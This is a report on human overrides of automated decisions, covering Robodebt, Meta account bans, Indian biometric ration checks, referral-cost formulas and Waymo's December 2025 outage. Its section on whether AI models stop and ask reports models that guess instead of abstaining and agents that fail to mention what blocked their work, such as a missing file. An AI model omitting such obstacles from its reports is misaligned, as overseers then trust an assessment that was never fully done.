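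Recipients reported their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it, but the tax office had annual totals. The software divided each annual total evenly across the year. Suppose a student received benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no income, then found a job and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. The software would spread the annual total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the student would appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or become irregular.

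The student could clear this up with payslips, if the employer still existed and anyone had kept them. The department left that to the recipient, effectively reversing the burden of proof, so people had to disprove a debt instead of the government having to prove one. Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). She found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase of the scheme, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Debts based on wrong data, or on correct data that the software had used wrongly, therefore went out with no review.

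More fundamentally, Holmes also found that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Katherine Prygodicz, who later led a class action, twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Some people went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

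The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it agreed to settle the class action and to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Recipients shared about A$112 million in 2022, but their lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024 and negotiated a larger one the next year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put it at A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million was compensation and the rest legal and administrative costs. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. The compensation averages A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment would wait until at least mid-2028, when the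 oldest debts will be about 13 years old.

The government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. On automation, Holmes had asked the government only to consider a legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions, and it promised to do so.

### Account bans at Meta

It can also be hard to reach a private company's staff about a decision the company has made. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, permanently bans accounts in two ways. It disables an account that collects too many "strikes" for ordinary violations within a year. It may also disable an account for a single violation it considers serious enough, such as a death threat or sexual material involving children. Someone can then lose years of photographs, contacts or business because of one mistake.

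In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, examined a permanent ban for the first time. Meta had banned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. People at Meta had made the decision, so the case is a poor example of an automated system acting beyond human control. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban.

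The wider criticism came from more than 750 public comments. Many people wrote that Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing of the kind. Others had lost accounts after a stranger took them over. Commenters described appeals that Meta rejected within moments, or an appeal button that did not work. Some opened a new account to pay for Meta's verified service, which includes access to support staff, and still got no useful help. Meta then banned some of the new accounts because their owners were already banned. After copyright complaints, one commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) had lost an Instagram account that was more than 15 years old.

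These comments are weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong. People with a grievance are the most likely to write, some may have broken the rules, and the Board called the experiences anecdotal. The Board could not rule on the commenters' bans because its charter does not let users appeal to it over a lost account.

The Board's objection to automated appeals applies at any error rate. It argued that an appeal is not effective if, like SASSA's, it reruns the same automated process on the same decision with the same inputs. If the software's output varies by chance, a second run may restore some accounts, but whether users broke the rules has little effect on which ones. The Board wanted users to be able to explain themselves in writing, but it did not ask for a person to read every appeal. It thought that better AI could take the explanations into account, with people giving priority to borderline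 cases. It considered this most important where a single violation leads to a ban.

Neither threat led to a prompt review when it appeared. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who twice passed her complaint to internal teams. The first time, Meta removed only a post that insulted her. The second time, reviewers found the threats and banned the account. The Board pointed out that someone without such connections would have had no recourse. In this report's terms, Meta had an override but had not documented it for the people who needed it.

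Those reviewers also had few options. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before the ban, it had restricted this account ten times, but only from broadcasting live, so the owner could still post threats. The next step was permanent removal. The Board suggested a temporary read-only mode and wanted a more detailed framework for judging serious cases. It recognised the tension Hart and Schauer described between detailed instructions, which can make reviewers miss what matters in an unusual case, and broad discretion, which can lead two reviewers to opposite decisions on the same facts.

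Meta said it welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld its ban, according to *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026). The Board treated the case as a pilot and issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta, so the company had nothing specific to accept or refuse. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later cases about accounts.

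### A missing override, a late one, or a wrong rule

At Warsaw, the crew wanted to brake but had no way to override the system. With an override, the spoilers and reversers would have worked several seconds earlier, and on Leyman's figures the aircraft would have stopped on the runway. Most banned Instagram users seem to have been in a similar position, since they could not reach the people who could have restored their accounts.

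The Michigan agency always had the power to withdraw a false accusation, and in 2017 it agreed to start using it. But it had already taken people's money, and a refund could not undo a bankruptcy. The journalist's complaint to Meta also led to the right decision, but only after she had been exposed to the threats for a long time. In cases like these, the remedy is to review the decision sooner or delay the consequences until the review is finished. Holmes recommended the second approach for Australian welfare debts, saying that staff should not begin or continue collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it. If Michigan had followed such a rule and properly told people about the accusations, a slow appeal would have done far less damage.

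Nobody could override Robodebt before it sent a notice, and many corrections came late. But its rule was also wrong, and reviewing individual cases could not have fixed that.

An official who examined the student's case and approved the averaged debt would not have made it lawful, because averaged income was not a sufficient basis for the debt, whether a computer or a person did the arithmetic. To act lawfully, the official would have had to override every debt that rested on averaging alone, which amounts to abolishing the rule. A compliance officer could decline to apply a rule to one recipient with unusual circumstances, but had no authority to end a national scheme that ministers had approved.

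The official could instead have collected payslips and worked out what the student earned in each fortnight. That would have been lawful, and some recipients might really have owed money. But this would have replaced the automated method with something like the old investigation, which the department had adopted averaging to avoid.

An override also helps only the person who gets it. If one in ten of the 400,000 people had disputed the debt and won, the other 360,000 would still have faced an unlawful demand. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that, in practice, members of the tribunal that heard individual welfare appeals repeatedly rejected averaging, yet the department went on using it for everyone else. Recipients who had never heard of these decisions kept paying.

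Overrides would have had a better chance of being enough if Parliament had made averaging lawful. Officials could then have treated the average as a first estimate and corrected it when a recipient showed that the income came from a different part of the year. Averaging would still have suited irregular earners badly, and many would have paid because they could not find the payslips or did not know they could object. But an official who corrected the estimate would have been handling an exception to a valid rule. Because averaging was in fact unlawful, the recipients who deserved relief were not exceptions.

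Individual decisions can still help expose a wrong rule if someone collects them. If ten tribunal members give the same reason for cancelling ten debts, the department has probably made the same mistake in thousands of others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made several recommendations for catching such mistakes. It recommended that Services Australia, which now runs welfare payments, tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions and that managers respond to what front-line staff tell them.

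Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. More information might have ended it sooner, but lack of information was not the main obstacle. The software could not have corrected itself. Holmes called such programmed rules "extremely rigid" in the report and noted that they stay in place until people change them, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Someone with authority over the whole scheme had to stop it, as the government did in November 2019.

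## Do overrides protect people? Evidence from two Indian welfare reforms

Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system show how much harm can follow when nobody overrides a computer in time. But neither government ran the same scheme with an override, so it is unclear how many people one would have protected. Two Indian states, Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand, allow a closer comparison. Both began checking welfare recipients' fingerprints, but Andhra Pradesh let staff pay people who could not pass the check, and Jharkhand mostly did not. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar evaluated both reforms in large randomised trials.

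### Paying the wrong person or refusing the right one

Biometric authentication confirms a person's identity by comparing a physical feature, usually a fingerprint, with a stored record. India's national system, Aadhaar, gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph. Welfare agencies use biometric checks to reduce "leakage", the gap between what the government sends out and what entitled people receive. Officials or shopkeepers take some of the difference by claiming benefits for "ghosts", people who do not exist.

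The identity check can allow payment to the wrong person or refuse the right one. Making it stricter usually reduces wrong payments but increases wrong refusals, because labourers with worn fingerprints fail it along with impostors. An override lets someone pay the labourer anyway, but a dishonest official can also use it to claim benefits for a ghost beneficiary. Neither the check nor the override stops a shopkeeper from scanning the right customer's finger and handing over 15 kg of rice instead of the 20 kg owed.

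### Andhra Pradesh: optional cards

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studies pensions for elderly, widowed and disabled people and a scheme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Recipients who enrolled received a Smartcard that stored their fingerprints. To collect their money, they put the card into a machine run by a woman from the village, and the machine prompted them to scan one of their ten fingers, chosen at random.

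The researchers drew lots to decide when each subdistrict in eight districts would get the system. About two years later, they compared 112 subdistricts that went first with 45 that went last. About 19 million people lived in the area.

The state never made the cards compulsory. Once 40% of a village's recipients had enrolled, everyone there, with or without a card, collected their money from the same woman. People without one showed their old documents and stamped a fingerprint on a paper list. Staff could also pay cardholders whose fingerprints did not match. After two years, still only about half of all payments went to cardholders.

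Another fallback in the state let a trusted official, the village revenue officer, approve a transaction if the technology failed. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) describes a separate survey in Krishna district, which used this fallback. About 2% of recipients there said they had lost their rations because of a technical failure, and the surveyors reported that staff resolved these problems quickly. Krishna is the state's richest district, however, and the survey had no comparison group.

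In the subdistricts that got Smartcards first, households earned 24% more from the employment scheme, although the government spent about the same. Leakage from the scheme fell from 30.7% to 18%, a reduction of 41%. The drop in leakage is less certain than the rise in earnings, because many households held several job cards and the researchers had to estimate how many. If Smartcards had made no difference, chance would produce a difference in leakage at least this large about 11% of the time.

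Muralidharan and colleagues found no evidence that the system excluded people. The share of households working on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%, and pension enrolment did not change. The researchers also ranked households by how much they received, and at every rank, households in the early subdistricts received at least as much as those in the late ones. Some people could still have lost money while others moved up past them, but a large excluded group would probably have shown up at the bottom of the ranking.

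### Jharkhand: compulsory checks

Jharkhand applied the check to food rations. People with a ration card can buy 5 kg of grain per household member each month from a licensed dealer, at 10% to 20% of the market price. The average household's full entitlement was worth Rs 595 a month, or 14% of the rural poverty line.

The state began giving dealers fingerprint machines in August 2016. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) again used a lottery, which gave machines to 87 subdistricts early and 45 later. In most shops, the dealer entered the ration card number and the machine listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to the card. One of them then scanned a finger. If the scan failed three times, the customer could ask for a one-time code by text message.

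When the reform began, about 23% of households had no linked member. The machine could not list anyone from these households, so a phone code could hardly help them. The code was also useless to people with worn fingerprints who had no phone or had registered an old number. The state had provided no effective manual override.

In early 2017, households with a linked member were receiving about as much as they would have without the machines. Households without one received Rs 49 a month less, which is 10.6% of what the average household received and 12.6% of what they would otherwise have received. The share of them that received nothing rose by 10 percentage points. The researchers estimate that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations because of the check. Leakage did not fall, partly because at most 3% of ration cards belonged to ghost beneficiaries, so the check could prevent little fraud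 of that kind.

In July 2017, the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer, a policy it called reconciliation. Suppose a dealer had handed out 85% of each monthly delivery for eight months. The records would show 8 × 15% = 120% of a month's supply still in the shop, so the state would send nothing. If the dealer had already sold that grain illegally, or it had spoiled, customers could get no grain.

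In the areas that had used the machines longest, the value of the grain sent to shops fell by 37% in the first month. Two-thirds of this cut came out of leakage and one-third out of what households received. Over four months, households bore about half of the cut. Dealers and customers complained, and the state suspended the policy that November. In the final journal version of the study, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost benefits at some point during the two reforms.

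### How much could an override have prevented?

Most of those people lost their rations because the state cut deliveries, not because a machine failed to identify them. The total combines 1.2 to 1.7 million people who got nothing when deliveries were cut with 300,000 who lost out from the fingerprint check. An override at the machine would mainly have helped the 300,000, or 15% to 20% of the total. It could not have helped a customer whose dealer had no grain, because someone would have had to override the delivery calculation and send more. Officials reportedly did this for many dealers who complained, but customers had no comparable way to ask for it.

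For the 300,000, the Jharkhand trial provides fairly good evidence. Shops that did not yet have machines served people who showed a paper ration card, which is close to what a manual override would have allowed. The lottery decided which shops these were, so the difference of Rs 49 a month is a reasonable estimate of what a paper fallback could have saved an unlinked household. The estimate may be too high, because a dealer with a machine might refuse to use the paper procedure or say that a customer had already collected the grain.

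Comparing the two states is much harder, because neither trial assigned overrides by lottery and the programmes differed in many other ways.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised grain |
| Who handed it over | Newly hired village women | Existing ration dealers |
| Speed | Cards used for about half of payments after two years | Over 90% of households reported checks at their shop within about six months |
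| Identity check | Optional | Compulsory |
| Main fallback | Old documents and a paper list | Text-message code |
| Who gained when leakage fell | Recipients | The government |

Muralidharan and colleagues think political priorities were the main reason the results differed. Andhra Pradesh wanted to make the programmes work better for recipients, while Jharkhand, following the central government, wanted to save money. They consider both aims legitimate, since the savings can pay for other public programmes. They doubt that administrative ability was the main reason, because Jharkhand introduced its system much faster than Andhra Pradesh despite ranking 17th of 19 states on a governance index, on which Andhra Pradesh ranked third.

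This is their judgement after studying both reforms, and the trials did not test it. If they are right, the government allowed overrides partly out of concern for recipients, which also led it to move slowly and keep the cards optional. A government more interested in savings might adopt the same override on paper, then discourage staff from using it. The evidence from Andhra Pradesh therefore shows that a state can reduce leakage without shutting many people out, but not how much the overrides contributed to protecting them.

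### The exchange with Drèze, Khera and Somanchi

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi had worked on an earlier survey of 890 households in Jharkhand, which concluded that the fingerprint check caused "pain without gain". They welcomed the trial's similar findings about the check. But in September 2020, on the website Ideas for India, they accused Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar of misleading the public about reconciliation.

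Drèze and his co-authors objected that public summaries of the study made the fall in leakage sound like an experimental result. Reconciliation had begun everywhere at once, so the researchers had to compare grain supplies before and after it. The critics also thought the state had recovered some previously stolen grain without lastingly reducing theft. They pointed out that leakage was above its earlier trend by the fourth month, according to the study's own estimates.

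Drèze and his co-authors were also sceptical of the claim that reconciliation could have worked without hurting customers. Muralidharan and his co-authors had estimated what would have happened if the state had ignored grain missing from earlier months, by comparing areas where dealers had built up eleven months of recorded stock with areas where they had built up two, and extrapolating to dealers with none. They estimated that leakage would have fallen by 13.4% of the value of the grain sent out, with no loss to households. Drèze and his co-authors called the argument "very speculative". It assumes that having a machine for longer affected the results only through the recorded stock, but dealers might also have used the extra months to learn how to get around the system.

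In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan et al. defended their methods and replied that their critics accepted most of the findings. Drèze et al. answered with a closing comment. *On the perils of embedded experiments* (2022), a Developing Economics post about a different case, later cited the criticism by Drèze et al. as an example of how the findings of randomised trials can be embellished on their way into policy. The critics seem right that the long-term effect on leakage remains unknown, but both sides agree that the compulsory check shut out people who were entitled to food.

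The critics describe Olasi, a widow whose fingerprints the machine cannot read. Before reconciliation, her dealer could quietly override the machine and give her rice anyway, because the next delivery would be the same size. After reconciliation, the state would treat that rice as still in the shop and deduct it from the next delivery, so the dealer would bear the loss. An override would therefore have protected Olasi only if the dealer could record it and the state counted the rice as given to her.

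### What does the override cost in fraud?

Because Andhra Pradesh made its Smartcards optional, some fraud continued. Leakage fell among people who had the cards, but the researchers found no reduction among those without. Ghosts still made up about a tenth of the households on the employment scheme's lists, since officials could still claim payments for them without a fingerprint. The researchers at first regarded the optional cards as a loophole, but later thought the state had probably been wise to accept some wrong payments so that it didn't turn away people who were entitled to benefits.

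The risk is greater when the person who can override the check also profits from fraud. Drèze and his co-authors report that some Jharkhand dealers told customers their fingerprints had failed when they had not. With a manual override, such a dealer could record a sale to someone who never came and keep the grain. Requiring a village revenue officer's approval, as in Krishna, would make this harder.

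How much fraud is worth accepting depends partly on public values. Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (2026) describes a survey in which respondents would accept about 192 ineligible people receiving benefits to prevent paperwork from shutting out 1,000 eligible ones. So they considered paying an ineligible person about five times as bad as refusing an eligible one.

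Even by this strict standard, Jharkhand cancelled too many ration cards. The state deleted about 144,000 cards in the study districts between October 2016 and May 2018, mostly ones without a linked Aadhaar number. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households. Keeping 100 of these cards would have protected 88 real households and let through 12 ghosts, or about 136 ghosts for every 1,000 real households, well below 192. The comparison is rough, because a few of the real households may have been ineligible and the survey's respondents were not judging Indian food rations. People in Jharkhand might put more weight on wrong refusals, which can be fatal. Drèze and his co-authors cite Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. The state had cancelled her family's card.

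### Ration checks in 2025 and 2026

By May 2018, more than 99% of ration cards in Jharkhand had a linked Aadhaar number, so the problem that the trial measured now affects far fewer households. But India has since begun a larger check, e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), which requires everyone listed on a ration card, about 810 million people, to verify their identity. According to India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion*, people can use a fingerprint or iris scan, but these scans often fail for manual labourers, elderly people and children. In other cases, the records are wrong. A farmer in Latehar, Jharkhand, discovered that someone had linked his Aadhaar number to his wife's ration card without his knowledge.

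The official procedure does provide for human review. Under an advisory from India's Department of Food and Public Distribution, people who live away from home can scan a fingerprint at a local shop, and their home state then compares their details with its ration records. Karishma VP explains in *Complete Ration Card e-KYC for Subsidized Benefits* that if the details do not match, field staff should investigate and the person should get time to correct them. As of October 2026 there was no national deadline, and the advisory did not provide for cancelling the cards of people who had not finished verification.

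States set their own timetables, however, and some people have lost their rations anyway. Down To Earth's *Weathered hands, worn rights* describes Chunni Bai Salvi, a villager in Rajasthan whose worn fingerprints the machine could not read when she tried to verify her identity in May. When she returned in June, the dealer told her that her card had been deleted. In January 2026, Lokmat Times' *Ration Card E-KYC* still warned readers that they could lose their grain and their place on the card if they did not complete the check.

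Fallbacks at the shop also vary. An unsigned consumer guide, CitizenNest's *Ration Card Biometric Authentication Failed at ePoS*, says that many states offer text-message codes but only some have a manual override for repeated failures. If that is accurate, many people still depend on text-message codes, which worked poorly in Jharkhand. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend letting shops check fingerprints offline, and deleting a card only after a field visit and at least 12 months without use, a rule that would have let Salvi keep hers.

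### A trial of the override itself

To isolate the effect of an override, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the benefit, the identity check and the speed of the reform the same. They could give every ration shop in a state the same machines and randomly assign the shops to three groups. The first would offer only text-message codes, the second would also let dealers serve people on paper, and the third would do the same but require a village official to approve each paper transaction. The state would replace grain handed out through an override just as it replaced other grain, so that dealers did not lose by helping people like Olasi. The shops with only codes would get an override after the trial.

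The trial need not be very large. Suppose 25% of people who fail the check go without grain in a given month, and an override would reduce this to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 247 households.

Customers of the same shop share a dealer, so each additional household from that shop adds less new information. With ten households per shop and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of households needed in each group rises by a factor of 1.9 to about 470, or 47 shops. If the override reduced the share only to 20%, each group would need about 2,070 households.

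Researchers would have to seek out people who fail the check, since a random sample would now contain few of them. They could use the machines' logs to find people whose fingerprints had failed, and lists of incomplete e-KYC checks to find others who had stopped coming to the shop. Interviewers would ask everyone how much grain they had received. To measure fraud, they would visit a sample of the households recorded as receiving grain through an override, to see whether the households existed and had collected it. A second trial in a state with different political priorities could test whether the same override protects as many people when officials are under pressure to save money.

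## How does an unusual case reach a person in time?

An override at a ration shop could help Olasi because the machine rejects her fingerprint while she is standing in front of a dealer who knows her. Many other automated decisions happen with nobody watching, so a person or the software must first identify the unusual case, and an operator must then have time to deal with it. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut left driverless taxis waiting in the middle of the street because too many needed human help at once.

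### Who notices?

A system can flag a case, a front-line worker can notice it, or the affected person can complain. The flag usually comes earliest. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a welfare program that alerts an official when income records conflict with what an applicant declared. In South Africa, such a flag would pick up both burial collections and undeclared salaries, so an official would still have to tell them apart.

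The same publication warns against assuming that systems hand over difficult cases on their own. A program may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built a way for it to pass the case to a person.

Front-line workers notice things the software has no data about. A ration dealer recognises a customer, and a bus driver sees that the robotaxi ahead has been standing at a green light for five minutes. These workers can help only if they can reach someone with authority over the system. An online-only service like the South African grant may have no front-line workers at all.

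The affected person often knows the decisive fact, such as what a deposit was for. But complaints come after the decision, and only from people who know about it, have the time to complain and can find the right form. Michigan's agency failed to notify many of the people it accused of fraud, so they could not object. People also rarely complain about a mistake in their favour. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore hear about some of its wrong refusals but almost none of its wrong payments.

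### When is a referral worth its cost?

If a system can estimate how likely it is to be right, it can use that estimate to decide which cases to refer to a person. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. In the general form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the system declines to answer when the probability that its best answer is right is no higher than 1 minus the penalty for declining, on a scale where the penalty for a mistake is 1.

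The cost of declining includes the reviewer's time and the reviewer's own mistakes. Let *p* be the system's probability of being right, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a review and *h* the reviewer's error rate. Accepting the system's answer costs *L*(1 − *p*) on average. Referring the case costs *c* + *hL*. A referral is therefore worthwhile when

1 − *p* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 8, and reviewers get 5% of cases wrong. The system should then refer any case in which its own chance of error exceeds 0.05 + 8/100 = 13%. If an error costs 1,000, this threshold drops to 5.8%. It never drops below 5%, however costly the error, because below that the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the system.

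Reviewers sometimes turn a sound decision into a bad one. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo driverless taxi in Austin, Texas. The car stopped correctly for a school bus picking up children, then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, Waymo and six other companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

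### Confident mistakes

Chow's rule needs the true value of *p*, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody knows it exactly in practice. But an inaccurate estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for declining is 0.2, so the system answers only when its probability of being right is above 0.8. Estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 would therefore lead to the same decision.

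An overconfident system makes this mistake every time. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in all its answers but is wrong on 30% of an unfamiliar group of cases. Its reported chance of error is 1%, below the 13% threshold for referral, so it refers none of them. The average loss per case is then 30, compared with 13 for a referral.

Developers can correct the confidence estimates by comparing them with results in cases that people have checked, but this works only for those kinds of case. A program with fixed rules, such as SASSA's bank check, may not estimate its confidence, so its designers have to specify which cases go to a person. They could, for instance, refer any refusal that depends on a single deposit into an otherwise empty account.

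Driverless cars have made confident mistakes too. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis in June 2026 because their software did not recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways after more of its cars drove into work zones. Software cannot refer a closure to a person if it does not recognise the closure.

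Out-of-distribution detection tries to find unusual cases by measuring how much a new case differs from the training cases, without relying on the model's confidence. One method treats each case as a point in a space with many dimensions and measures its distance to the nearest training cases. Another trains several models on the same data and refers cases to a person when the models disagree, since they tend to disagree more where training data were scarce.

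These methods detect unusual data, which may have little to do with whether the decision is wrong. A person with a very strange bank statement may clearly qualify for the grant, while a burial deposit looks like any other deposit of the same size.

Learning to defer takes account of the reviewer's strengths as well as the model's. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes the usual version, which has one model and one person and learns when to refer from correctly labelled past cases and the person's own decisions. Suppose the model gets 10% of one kind of case wrong and the reviewer 1%. With the costs above, a referral is worthwhile because 10% exceeds 1% + 8%, although a single threshold of 13% would have left the case with the model. For another kind of case, the model might get 20% wrong and the reviewer 25%, and then even a free review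 would do harm. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with the work already done that day. But the method has the least data on unanticipated cases, where help may matter most, because nobody has past decisions about them.

A system that keeps learning from its reviewers can also stop referring cases too soon. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system receives the correct answer only for the cases it refers. If its first few answers to some kind of question happen to be right, it may stop referring that kind, and no reviewer will see its later mistakes. The paper's algorithm avoids this by assuming that the system's accuracy is near the bottom of the range that the reviews so far allow. It therefore refers many cases at first and fewer as the evidence builds up.

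### How many cases will people have to review?

If exceptions are rare, even a good detector refers mostly ordinary cases. For example, if 1% of 100,000 cases are exceptions, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest, it refers 800 exceptions and 4,950 ordinary cases.

| | Referred | Not referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary cases | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
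| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the referrals, 13.9% are real exceptions. If the system gets every exception wrong and everything else right, this is just above the 13% needed to justify the reviews at the costs used earlier. The reviewers correct 760 of the 800 exceptions but also introduce errors into about 250 ordinary cases that the system had right.

Suppose managers make the detector sensitive enough to find 95% of exceptions, and it now flags 15% of ordinary cases. Reviewers would receive 15,800 cases instead of 5,750, which means 10,050 more reviews to find 150 more exceptions. Only 1.5% of the additional cases would be exceptions. If reviewers get 5% of these additional cases wrong, reviewing them will do more harm than good, even if reviewers' time costs nothing.

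Better information helps more than greater sensitivity. If an applicant could tick a box saying that a deposit was for a burial, and this cut the false flag rate from 5% to 1% without losing any real exceptions, reviewers would receive 1,790 cases, and 45% of them would be exceptions. Some applicants would tick the box untruthfully, so the reduction would be smaller.

The 200 missed exceptions can still reach a person through a worker or a complaint. If staff randomly checked 1% of the unreferred cases, about 940, they would expect to see only two of the 200. The checks are still useful because they can show that the detector is missing a kind of case nobody had thought of, and over several months they give a rough estimate of how many exceptions it misses.

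### Do AI models stop and ask?

A general-purpose language model can decline to answer, ask what the user meant, or report that something blocked its work. In 2025, models often did none of these. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined, such as those that lacked a necessary fact or rested on a false premise. Training in step-by-step reasoning improved models' mathematics but made them decline 24% less often on average.

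In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame scoring for part of this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses gets a better score. OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but if an error costs 100 and a referral costs 13, as in the example above, using the older model costs about 75 per question and using the newer one costs about 33.

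Asking for clarification raises a similar difficulty. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested AI agents on programming tasks with details removed and let them ask about those details. Agents that asked did considerably better, but the models had trouble telling which tasks were missing details.

Models have become far more capable since then, but they do not always report problems more reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so whoever sets up the agent can fix part of the problem.

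If an agent assesses a grant application without mentioning that it could not open the undertaker's receipt, the official sees a finished assessment and has no reason to look further. Ordinary software could guard against this by checking whether the agent opened every document in the file. Developers can also put the same question to a model several times and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. Saketos and colleagues used this signal with Qwen models on mathematical and medical questions. A model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, as they note.

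### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent requests for help, and these requests caused much of the trouble. Waymo designs its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. The assistants respond to these requests but do not drive the car, and the software can accept or reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

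The main outage began at 1:09 pm on a Saturday, after a fire at an electrical substation, and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo said the cars had little difficulty with the dark traffic signals for the first few hours. Around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, the assistants took longer to reply, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

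Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road. The checks had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well, but they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays, so the figure overstates how many cars were waiting for an assistant.

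Emergency services had a separate telephone hotline to Waymo, and it was overloaded too. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent most of the time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire in Chinatown. At the substation, firefighters had to move a robotaxi before they could make room for more crews.

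The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The public reported most of them, 32 through the city's general helpline and seven through the emergency number. The city thinks the true number was higher because its staff were too busy to write everything down. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, which prevented new trips but did not move the cars that were already stuck.

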